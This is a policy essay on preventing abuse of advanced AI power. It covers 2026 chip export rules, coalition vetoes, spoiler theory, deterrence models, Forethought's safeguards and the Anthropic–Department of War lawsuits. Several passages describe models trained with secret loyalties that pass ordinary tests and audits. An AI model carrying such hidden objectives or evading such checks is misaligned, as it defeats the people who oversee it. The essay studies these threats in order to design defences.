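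A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says its purpose is to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it makes three main changes that affect other states:

- Exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.
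- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.
- The rule formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights.

The threshold for remote access is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s across a data centre or linked group of them. Under the diffusion rule, a company in a middle-group country could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

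The 2026 rule restricts much more than it rewards. If a Malaysian government banned secret loyalties and admitted inspectors, the licence requirement would still apply. An American cloud company building in Malaysia might be exempt, but a local competitor would not be. This may reduce smuggling, but it also favours the companies that already control most of the world's computing capacity. The addition of Brazil is not surprising, because Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned that controls on one set of countries would push smugglers towards others, perhaps in Latin America.

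The United States offers rewards separately, through a supply-chain partnership called Pax Silica. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries supported the partnership by June 2026, and that it includes $50 million in American assistance and emphasizes growth over restrictions. In November, the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration to protect AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration creates five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

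America therefore already has most of the tools that O'Keefe and Belfield would use, but it has not combined them. It could do so by exempting a country from chip licences once independent inspectors had confirmed that the country's developers and government met agreed limits on abuse. Countries would need to know those limits in advance, or the exemption would become one more concession to trade for changes in tariffs or military spending. A common standard would also save officials from negotiating dozens of separate deals, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubt they have the capacity to do.

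### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree on a Manchester Compact during Britain's presidency. Leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good.

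Britain's proposal offers other countries a small benefit, the expertise of its AI Security Institute, but does not propose to withhold chips, trade or anything else from those that refuse. The terms could still change, since Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the four principles were meant "to start the conversation" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

Human control is also a weak safeguard against abuse of power, because an army of robots that always obeys a dictator is under human control. Independent checks would be more useful, especially if they covered models that governments commission for themselves.

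### Whether the coalition would concentrate power in its leader

A coalition that decides who gets advanced chips gives great power to its leading member. A president could threaten to cut off an ally over an unrelated dispute, and some of the technical safeguards would make that threat worse. Belfield describes chips that stop working without regular electronic approval. This would make smuggled chips useless, but it would also let whoever issues the approvals shut down another country's data centres. Belfield accepts that critics could call the agreement unfair because it allows some states a dangerous capability and denies it to others, a criticism also made of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

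One reply is that the United States already has much of this power and uses it alone. The November 2026 rule took effect the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterwards. A formal coalition could at least require consultation, and O'Keefe wants it to have procedures that "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". Winter-Levy reports a different argument for tight control, that exporting large computing clusters could turn a two-country race into a race among several, with less time for safety testing. That argument supports limiting the number of frontier projects, but not leaving one government in charge of them.

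Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies build frontier AI together, and expects Washington to make the final decisions because it would not risk being outvoted. Allies could object or leave. Losing them would hurt the project, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. But Belfield doubts that East Asian allies, which rely on American protection, could credibly join a rival project. Belfield still ranks an allied project as less prone to misuse than a national or corporate one. The ranking rests on judgement, though a leader who has to persuade several governments would plausibly find it harder to carry out a secret plan.

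A veto would protect allies better than a right to be consulted. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, such as a say over the most advanced models, and suggests that sharing power could help prevent dangerous concentrations of it. Belfield describes chips that would give each party a veto by starting a frontier training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically. Suppose four states hold keys, and each independently has a 50% chance of approving an abusive project and a 95% chance of approving a legitimate one.

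| Approval needed | Abusive project goes ahead | Legitimate project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state alone | 50% | 95% |
| Any three of the four | 31% | 99% |
| All four | 6% | 81% |

Three approvals might be enough for ordinary commercial models, while models that an army will use might need unanimous approval. These thresholds would give less protection than they appear to, because allies that depend on the leading state for their defence would not decide independently.

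A veto over training also does not control how a government uses a model it already has. If an American president turned existing AI systems against the country's own institutions, allies could stop supplying chipmaking machines and new chips, but the chips already in American data centres would keep working. If those chips needed remote approval to run, allies could stop them at once, but few governments would give foreigners the power to switch off computers their army uses.

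## Dealing with actors whom rewards and penalties do not move

A government that refuses to let foreigners switch off its army's computers may be planning to abuse them, or it may just fear that the foreigners would use the switch in a trade dispute. The refusal looks the same from outside in either case. A better guarantee against misuse of the switch might win over a fearful government, but it would do nothing about one that was planning abuse.

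An actor is unresponsive if no reward or penalty that a regulator can credibly promise would change its conduct. Unresponsiveness has at least five possible causes, and each affects a different part of the compliance condition.

| Why the actor does not respond | Effect on the calculation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It distrusts the offer | It discounts the reward, R | A guarantee by a third party, or a reward held in escrow |
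| It cannot comply | The cost, C, is beyond its means | Money, technical help or more time |
| It expects not to be caught | The chance of a penalty, p, is close to zero | Inspection and protection for informants |
| It values power above any reward | The gain, G, exceeds anything on offer | Denial |
| It expects success to remove the enforcer | The penalty disappears if the abuse works | Denial, before the abuse can work |

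Denial means removing an actor's means or opportunity to act, rather than changing its motive. It does needless harm when the actor would have accepted a bargain. For example, a start-up that ignores an audit rule because it can't afford an auditor needs money. Cutting off its computing power would destroy a company that was willing to comply.

### Fear, greed and total ambition

Much of the evidence on distrust comes from civil wars. Walter's *Committing to Peace* reports that only a third of negotiations to end civil wars between 1940 and 1992 produced a settlement that the parties carried out. Fighters almost always went back to war unless a third party stepped in to enforce or verify the terms. According to a model in *Civil War Termination*, this may be because each side knows that sharing power is a gamble that ends with it either controlling the government or being wiped out, so fighting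 on can be safer.

Suppose a rebel group values a share of power at 40, would lose 100 if betrayed, and puts the chance of betrayal at one half. An offer to share power is then worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 100 = −30, and the group will keep fighting if it would lose only 20 by doing so. Raising the value of the share to 50 still leaves the offer at −25, which is too low. A guarantor that cuts the chance of betrayal to 10% raises the value of the original offer to 26. Similarly, if a developer turns down a subsidy for opening its models to inspection, the regulator should find out whether the developer fears leaks to a rival. If it does, a more trustworthy inspector would achieve more than a bigger subsidy.

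But fear does not explain every refusal. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000, first published in 1997) studies "spoilers", leaders and parties who use violence to undermine a peace agreement. Stedman distinguishes them mainly by their goals. A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as security or a share of power. A greedy spoiler wants more when the risks are low and settles for less when they are high. A total spoiler wants all the power and will not change its mind. The article compares five cases from the 1990s in which the United Nations was the main outside body overseeing the agreement.

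| Spoiler | Type | Main strategy used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RENAMO, rebels in Mozambique | Limited | Money and recognition, tied to democratic rules | Accepted losing an election and disarmed |
| UNITA, rebels in Angola | Greedy | Concessions | Returned to war in 1992; about 300,000 people died |
| State of Cambodia, the incumbent government | Greedy | Concessions | Won more power than its election result justified |
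| Khmer Rouge, rebels in Cambodia | Total | Going ahead without them | Lost influence, and a split all but destroyed them in 1997 |
| CDR, Hutu extremists in Rwanda | Total | A threat to withdraw peacekeepers | Genocide; more than 800,000 people died |

Concessions worked only with the limited spoiler, RENAMO, and even then neighbouring countries had to warn its leader that he would lose his new legitimacy if he returned to war. In Rwanda, the UN threatened to leave to pressure the president, who was stalling, but the threat encouraged the extremists, who wanted the UN gone. A government could make the same mistake by threatening to stop auditing an AI company whose chief executive wants the auditors gone.

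The problem may also lie with one person. Stedman notes that a settlement in Zimbabwe became possible only after Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith as leader. Some companies might also cooperate once their boards replaced the chief executive. In other cases, the leader would like to comply but is afraid of followers who object.

Stedman studied only five cases and calls his findings provisional. It is also hard to identify a spoiler's type independently of its behaviour. Stedman classes UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, as greedy, but adds that he would have kept his promises only if the consequences of breaking them had been extremely severe. An official in 1992 could hardly have told such a person from a total spoiler. Newman and Richmond (2006), in *Peace Building and Spoilers*, make a different criticism, that an imposed or badly designed peace process can itself encourage spoiling. Similarly,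 if six large AI companies draft a safety standard and a seventh rejects it, the fault may be in the standard.

Stedman observed that spoilers who have signed an agreement tend to work by stealth, complying just enough to seem sincere while keeping their ability to attack. This applies particularly well to AI companies, where a chief executive with a secret loyalty to protect would have strong reason to sign safety pledges and pass routine audits. A good compliance record is therefore weak evidence of good intentions.

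### When the problem is the person

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, consider leaders whom ordinary bargains might not satisfy. They call people "malevolent" if they score very high on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Mao and Stalin. They suspect that such people are overrepresented among leaders, since several of these traits involve a craving for power and may help people get it.

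Althaus and Baumann caution that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who caused disasters, and that political instability or extremist ideology might explain the disasters better than personality does. They describe the evidence connecting malevolent leaders to wider risks, such as great-power war, as fairly weak. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* recommends working on the problem only sometimes, because the organization knows of fewer good opportunities to work on it than on its top priorities.

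The main proposal is to develop tests of malevolence that a clever candidate cannot fake, and use them when choosing leaders. Current tests rely mostly on interviews and questionnaires, in which people can lie. The most dangerous people have enough self-control to avoid prison and therapy, so they rarely receive a diagnosis, and findings about convicted psychopaths may not apply well to them.

Even a good test would wrongly flag many people, because extreme malevolence is rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, and that a test identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 9 dangerous people and about 50 harmless ones, so roughly 85% of those it flagged would be harmless. A positive result might justify a closer background check, but not barring someone from office. Althaus and Baumann also warn that governments might falsely brand their opponents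 as psychopaths. They acknowledge that the most promising political remedies may be old ones such as checks and balances, which don't require anyone to judge a leader's character.

### How a wrong diagnosis shows

A regulator can learn about an actor's motives by changing one term of an offer and observing the response. If a developer says it cannot afford an audit and still refuses when the government pays, cost was not the obstacle. If it says it fears leaks and then rejects an inspector it nominated, it probably has another reason. If each concession leads to a new demand, the regulator may have mistaken greed for fear. A threat that makes an actor with modest demands more aggressive suggests the opposite mistake. The regulator should write down in advance which response would change its mind, because it is easy to interpret almost any response as confirmation afterwards.

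Officials also have motives to misread the evidence. The United States had armed Savimbi for years, and when he rejected the 1992 election result, it tended at first to believe his account. UN representatives assumed that anyone who signed an agreement had done so in good faith, and mediators who had spent months on a settlement kept treating every demand as negotiable. In January 1994 the UN commander in Rwanda, Roméo Dallaire, warned headquarters about militias trained to carry out a genocide. Headquarters ignored his request for better equipment and told him to search for weapons only alongside local authorities, some of whom he had implicated in his warning. A ministry that depends on one company's AI would have similar reasons to accept that company's explanations.

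Deciding too early that someone will never compromise can be just as dangerous. The French military had close ties to Rwanda's Presidential Guard and came to see the mainly Tutsi rebels as the side that wanted everything. According to Stedman, this supported the extremists' version of the conflict, and the military ignored clear signs that the extremists were planning genocide. In Mozambique, observers had called RENAMO "the Khmer Rouge of Africa". If the UN had acted on that description, it would never have tried the concessions that helped end the war.

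The same question applies to China and the United States. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", although many Americans describe a race as already under way. In 2024 a US congressional commission proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. If the United States decides that China cannot be persuaded, it will stop making offers and speed up its own projects. China would then have good reason to speed up too, which the United States would take as proof that it had been right. Rendall and colleagues fear that such a race could end in war or in the loss of human control over AI. They could be wrong about China's intentions, which are hard to judge from outside. But making an offer that China refuses would do little harm, whereas assuming that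 China will refuse could start a race that neither country wanted and that would be difficult to stop.

### Penalties that vanish when the abuse succeeds

The original compliance condition assumed that an abuser keeps the gain and that the enforcer survives to punish. Now suppose that an abuse succeeds with probability s, and that success lets the abuser cancel the penalty, perhaps by controlling the courts. The penalty then matters only when the attempt fails, which happens with probability 1 − s. The expected penalty falls from pF to (1 − s)pF, and the actor complies if

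R − C ≥ G − (1 − s)pF

The table uses the numbers from the earlier worked example, with a gain of 100, a compliance cost of 10 and a 0.2 chance of a penalty if the attempt fails.

| Chance of success, s | Smallest penalty that works if the reward is 20 | Smallest reward that works if the penalty is 450 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 65 |
| 0.9 | 4,500 | 101 |
| 1 | No penalty works | 110 |

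When the chance of success s is 0.9, the penalty has to be ten times the original, which is more than the earlier example firm's annual turnover of 4,000. Deterrence is therefore weakest when a plot is most likely to succeed, so a law that deters a clumsy plotter may have no effect on a well-placed one.

In the table, the gain is 100 whether or not the attempt succeeds. This fits a company that profits while it prepares, but someone who fails to take over a state may gain nothing. If the actor gains only by succeeding, the expected gain is 100s, and the required penalty is 400 at s = 0.5 and 4,000 at s = 0.9. At s = 0.1 no penalty is needed, because the attempt isn't worth making even without one. The required penalty therefore grows tenfold between s = 0.5 and s = 0.9, compared with fivefold in the table.

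A similar term appears in a model of rivalry between states. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race to build human-level AI with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of the attempt. With I = 10 and D = 1,000, the prize must exceed 9,100 to justify a strike when π is 0.1, but only about 122 when π is 0.9. Submarines and hidden missiles deter a strike by keeping π low. In the model's AI race, the winner dominates the loser in every domain, so nobody can retaliate. This is a strong assumption, since a lead in AI may not bring complete dominance, but the logic would hold for any contest whose winner can disarm the losers.

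Lowering s makes every existing penalty a stronger deterrent. Cutting s from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the smallest effective penalty from 4,500 to 900. This does as much for deterrence as raising the chance of a penalty from 0.2 to 1.

### Safeguards that remove the opportunity

Forethought recommends several safeguards that would make it harder for a small group to misuse advanced AI, whatever the group's motives. They would work mainly by ensuring that no single person has everything a plot needs.

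The simplest restriction is to require approval by several people. A company could require more than one person to agree before anyone uses a model without its usual restrictions, and have several people review all the code used in development. Forethought also wants different teams of humans to control different stages of development, even after AI can do all the work. Otherwise, a chief executive with obedient AI systems could approve each stage alone.

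Security measures must also apply to senior executives, who may have or demand access that nobody else has. One useful check is a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a model's weights as soon as training ends. If the company stores copies of the code in several safe places and regularly checks the model against them, it can show that nobody has altered the model since.

A fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when training ended, so outsiders also need to examine how the model was made. Ordinary tests may not be enough, because someone may have trained a secretly loyal model to pass them. Forethought therefore wants auditors to see the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the training code and the record of changes to it. Independent auditors are preferable because they have fewer conflicts of interest. If a company refuses to give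 them full access, Forethought suggests giving full access to an internal team and less to an external one. That is a poor substitute when the suspect is the chief executive, who employs the internal team. Methods for finding hidden objectives are still developing, so a clean audit lowers the probability of a secret loyalty but does not rule it out.

A single request often looks innocent, because lobbying a legislator is legal and searching for software flaws is the first step in fixing them. Logs let a reviewer look for a pattern that may appear only over many sessions, and see who made the requests and what their job was. The records have to go to someone the user cannot dismiss.

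How well whistleblower protection works depends on how many people know about a plot. If each of them has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 65% with ten people and 27% with three. If fear of retaliation cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance with ten people falls to 18%. As AI replaces staff and fewer people know, AI systems could do some of the reporting. Forethought suggests that they alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. Such a system would need careful design, because people would soon ignore it or switch it off if it often raised false alarms.

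Forethought supports these measures with arguments, but most of the measures have no track record yet against a determined chief executive. To get evidence, it proposes having an authorised team test all the safeguards together under realistic conditions. However, extra approvals slow research, and some monitoring could create legal problems. Forethought argues that developers should look for versions that take little of researchers' time, because these are easier to introduce and harder to justify removing.

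### Sharing capabilities without spreading them

Letting more people use the model would prevent exclusive access, but if the model can design weapons, wide access would help terrorists and hostile states. Locking the model away from everyone avoids both dangers only if nobody gets around the restriction, because one person who did would have exclusive access.

The number of bodies with access affects the risks of abuse and leaks differently. Suppose each body independently has a 20% chance of going along with an abuse by the others and a 2% chance each year of letting the capability leak.

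| Bodies with access | Chance that all of them would go along with an abuse | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 20 | Almost zero | 33% |

The first few bodies provide most of the protection against abuse, while the risk of a leak keeps growing with each one added. On these invented numbers, three to five bodies would be sensible for a dangerous capability. They must be independent, because five agencies that answer to the same president give little more protection than one. As with access for other states, letting the bodies use a monitored server is safer than giving each a copy.

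Forethought would share different capabilities to different degrees:

- **Strategy and general office work:** usually with the public, because most uses are beneficial and wide access keeps anyone from gaining an overwhelming advantage.
- **Cyber capabilities:** first with those who protect critical systems, under supervision by several parties, and more widely once the defences are in place.
- **AI research:** with the company's employees and its auditors, so that nobody can build a secret loyalty too sophisticated for the others to detect.
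- **Weapons development:** with few people, but under the oversight of several government bodies.

The scheme is harder to apply than it looks from the list, because a single model may have all of these capabilities. A developer would have to release a version that refuses weapons work and keep the unrestricted one for a few supervised users. People trying to prevent proliferation and people trying to prevent coups would then disagree mostly about how many such users to allow. The first group would cite the last column of the table, and the second would cite the middle one. Both groups have reason to oppose the arrangement that often arises by default, in which one company's executives decide alone.

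### States that refuse every offer

The safeguards above depend on a government willing to impose them. When a state rejects both the benefits and the rules of an international agreement, other states can impose sanctions, withhold what it needs or threaten force.

Broad economic sanctions have the same weakness as other penalties, because a ruler who cares more about power than about national income can let the population absorb the losses. Cutting off particular resources can work even if the ruler's preferences never change. In Stedman's successful cases, outside support for the spoiler had ended or fallen sharply. RENAMO's patron, South Africa, wanted the war to end, and RENAMO had no easy way to finance more fighting, while UNITA and the Khmer Rouge could raise money on illegal markets. Export controls on AI chips follow the same logic, and they too depend on every important supplier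 taking part.

A coalition can also go ahead without a state that refuses to take part. Stedman calls this the "departing train" strategy. In Cambodia, the UN declared the Khmer Rouge's demands illegitimate, set a date for the election and moved its troops to protect the vote. The strategy worked partly because China and Thailand, which had influence over the Khmer Rouge, accepted the timetable. An AI coalition could similarly set a date for its standards to take effect, let the missing state join later and focus on defending its members. But the UN needed the incumbent Cambodian government to take part, so it overlooked that government's violence during the campaign. A coalition formed against one abusive state may likewise ignore abuses by members it needs.

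Threats of force are the riskiest option because, according to Stedman, total spoilers call bluffs, and a threat that nobody carries out strengthens them at home. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang nevertheless make a threat central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state came close to controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project to protect themselves. The sabotage could range from covert action to open attacks on data centres. They expect this prospect to deter any state from making the attempt. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

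Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that the threat might not deter anyone. A state that obeys loses its project, and so does a state that suffers sabotage, so it might as well continue. Suppose the project is worth V, sabotage succeeds with probability q, and it does extra damage D beyond the loss of the project. Ignoring running costs, stopping is better only if

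qD ≥ (1 − q)V

If V is 100, the extra damage D must be at least 25 when q is 0.8 and at least 100 when q is 0.5. A threat only to disable the project (D = 0) deters nobody unless it is certain to work. It might still work by denial, since a project that faces an 80% chance of sabotage will usually fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) similarly reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that even a state that keeps racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They add that the temptation to attack comes from the race itself, so rivals would feel it even if no one had named it. They aim to make that temptation less dangerous through gradual escalation, talks and inspections that both sides can trust.

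Critics also doubt that states could know when to act. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to improve in many small and uneven steps, with no obvious threshold for an attack. A state that advanced far enough unnoticed could then protect itself from any later attack, which is again the problem of a high s. Mazarr also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects mainly that a rival's progress is hard to observe, and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts the whole scheme. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research would be a reasonable red line, that most projections leave months or years between that point and superintelligence,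 and that some ambiguity can help a deterrent. They may be right about ambiguity when the forbidden act is visible, as a cyberattack on a power grid would be, but it is a worse basis for bombing a data centre whose contents outsiders cannot see.

If a coalition decided together whether to respond to a violation, its voting rule would matter. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies the trade-off between credible deterrence and escalation after a false alarm, using a coalition of four. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently recognises a real violation 80% of the time and sees one that isn't there 10% of the time. If one vote is enough to act, the coalition responds to 99.8% of real violations but also acts in 34% of cases where there is no violation. Requiring two votes changes these rates to 97% and 5%. Requiring all four almost eliminates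 false alarms, but the coalition then responds to only 41% of real violations and its threat loses credibility. Members who share intelligence would make the same mistakes, so the real false-alarm rate under the two-vote rule would be higher than 5%.

Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with the safeguards against a coup. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that such deterrence largely requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but not secure enough to keep out rival states. Forethought wants security strong enough to stop foreign agents from inserting secret loyalties. A country that follows Forethought's advice would become harder to sabotage, and its rivals might see that as aggressive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes,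 which would be dangerously unstable. Inspections partly resolve this conflict, because they let rivals see into a project without being able to damage it.

The threat of sabotage is a poor tool against abuse of power. It might stop one state from dominating the rest, but a ruler who uses modest AI systems against the population would never cross the red line that triggers it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores a less aggressive policy, in which the United States would reduce the risk of preventive war by convincing adversaries that it would not use advanced AI to trample them. It claims only that the idea deserves to be weighed against others. Mazarr combines promises of restraint with good intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience, so that an attacker could not expect to escape retaliation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise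 recommends preparing to withstand whatever course AI takes. Resilience does not change a foreign ruler's motives, but it makes an attack less likely to succeed, and other states can build it without that ruler's consent.

### Whether a leader could remove the safeguards

Someone powerful enough to seize a state may be powerful enough to cancel audits first. Forethought accepts that a leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to power, but argues that removing some of them takes more than one party. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service without the supplier, and a company cannot repeal a statute. Other safeguards, such as a company's internal policies, are easier both to introduce and to abolish. Even where a leader could legally abolish a safeguard, the people who would lose information or influence might be strong enough to prevent it.

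Forethought also expects many potential abusers to be opportunists, who would take power if it were easy but would not work for years to get it. It thinks removing easy opportunities might therefore prevent most attempts. There is no good way to check whether it would, and a determined plotter would still be a threat even if it did. Leaders who do not know who will end up in a position to seize power have a further reason to agree to limits now, although this reason weakens as it becomes clear who is ahead.

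Safeguards can help even if a determined leader eventually removes them, because the leader has to begin while success is still uncertain. In the example above, a penalty of 1,000 would not deter someone with a 0.9 chance of success, but it would deter someone with a 0.5 chance. If a chief executive must dismiss the auditors before gaining decisive power, other people see the dismissal while courts and directors can still respond. This works only if the dismissal automatically triggers a response, such as a halt to deployment, because otherwise the chief executive can call the dismissal a cost-saving measure and continue.

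Parties cannot be relied on to check each other if they want the same thing or if one can coerce the other. A government and its main AI supplier could agree to drop the contract terms that restrain them both, or the government could threaten the supplier until it gave in. Forethought advises against merging AI development into a single national project unless other risks make it necessary, because a merger would put both parties under one command. It is safer to give each safeguard to someone who would lose by its removal and whom the leader cannot dismiss. A chief executive can quickly cancel an audit that only company policy requires, but if a statute and several customers' contracts also require it, the executive would have to persuade the legislature and those customers too.

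## Limiting the government that holds the tools

Laws and customers' contracts can restrain an AI company's chief executive, but the government writes the laws and may be the company's most important customer. A government that can inspect models, cancel contracts and shut a company out of a market has the means to punish abuse. It could also use those powers to obtain AI for its own abuses, or to punish a company that refuses to help.

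Penalties may work even better at making companies comply with a government's demands than at deterring secret abuse. In the earlier example, a company that secretly abused its power had a 0.2 chance of incurring a penalty, so a penalty of 500 had an expected cost of 100. A company that refuses a government's demand does so openly, so its chance of incurring the penalty is close to 1 and the expected cost is nearly 500. Unless someone limits what officials may punish, the same power deters an honest refusal about five times as strongly as a hidden abuse. In 2026, two American courts reached different answers about where those limits lie.

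### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Anthropic's usage policy let the Department analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these prohibitions through the software or see how the Department used the model.

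In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also offered to help the Department switch suppliers.

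On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

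Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. A formal designation followed on 3 March. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the government relied on two statutes, a narrow one for defence systems and a 2018 act covering federal procurement more widely. Anthropic had to challenge the use of each statute in a different court.

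| Instrument | How the government used it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New work on the Department's AI platform | Offered if Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses" | No agreement |
| Defense Production Act | Threatened, to compel supply | The Department chose exclusion instead |
| President's order to all agencies | Ended federal use of Claude, after a phase-out in some departments | Judge Lin found unlawful retaliation |
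| Ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | Covered all business, even unrelated to defence | The government conceded that it had no statutory basis |
| Designation under the defence statute | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | Judge Lin set it aside |
| Exclusion under the 2018 act | Removed Claude from the Department's supply chain | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a chance to respond first. The defence statute concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. She also doubted the government's reasons. Its whole case for the designation was a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The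 day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract.

The main concern in the memorandum was that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government stopped defending that claim because nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model once the Department has installed it. Government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. According to Fortune (2026), they told the court that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Department to evaluate. That would be a reason to distrust every supplier, and Lin noted that the government had conceded this.

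On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by two votes to one. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the act does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. The majority also found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

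Both rulings stand for now, because the majority accepted that the defence statute has a narrower definition. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

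Winning in court might not bring the Pentagon's classified work back to Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the migration was nearly complete. The rest of the government has been less hostile. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model, and four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling the company signed the White House accord alongside the president. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes some disagreement within the administration over the company.

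### Elected authority and a company's refusal

The government's best argument is that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces under laws that Congress passes, while nobody votes for the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) makes the more careful point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

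Michael gave two examples in court declarations. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. Waiting for a supplier's approval would be impractical for an army. He also said that an Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the two limits, and Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that operation.

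The argument for the company is that permission for all lawful uses protects citizens only as well as the law does, and a president who intends to abuse AI has a good deal of influence over how government lawyers read the law. Soldiers and analysts have been able to refuse orders, but as AI replaces them, the supplier may be one of the few parties left who can.

A company's ability to refuse the government is a weak safeguard, however. Anthropic could not detect a breach of its terms, and its rival OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time the government cut Anthropic off. A company might also refuse something that voters want and the law properly allows, and citizens cannot appeal its decision.

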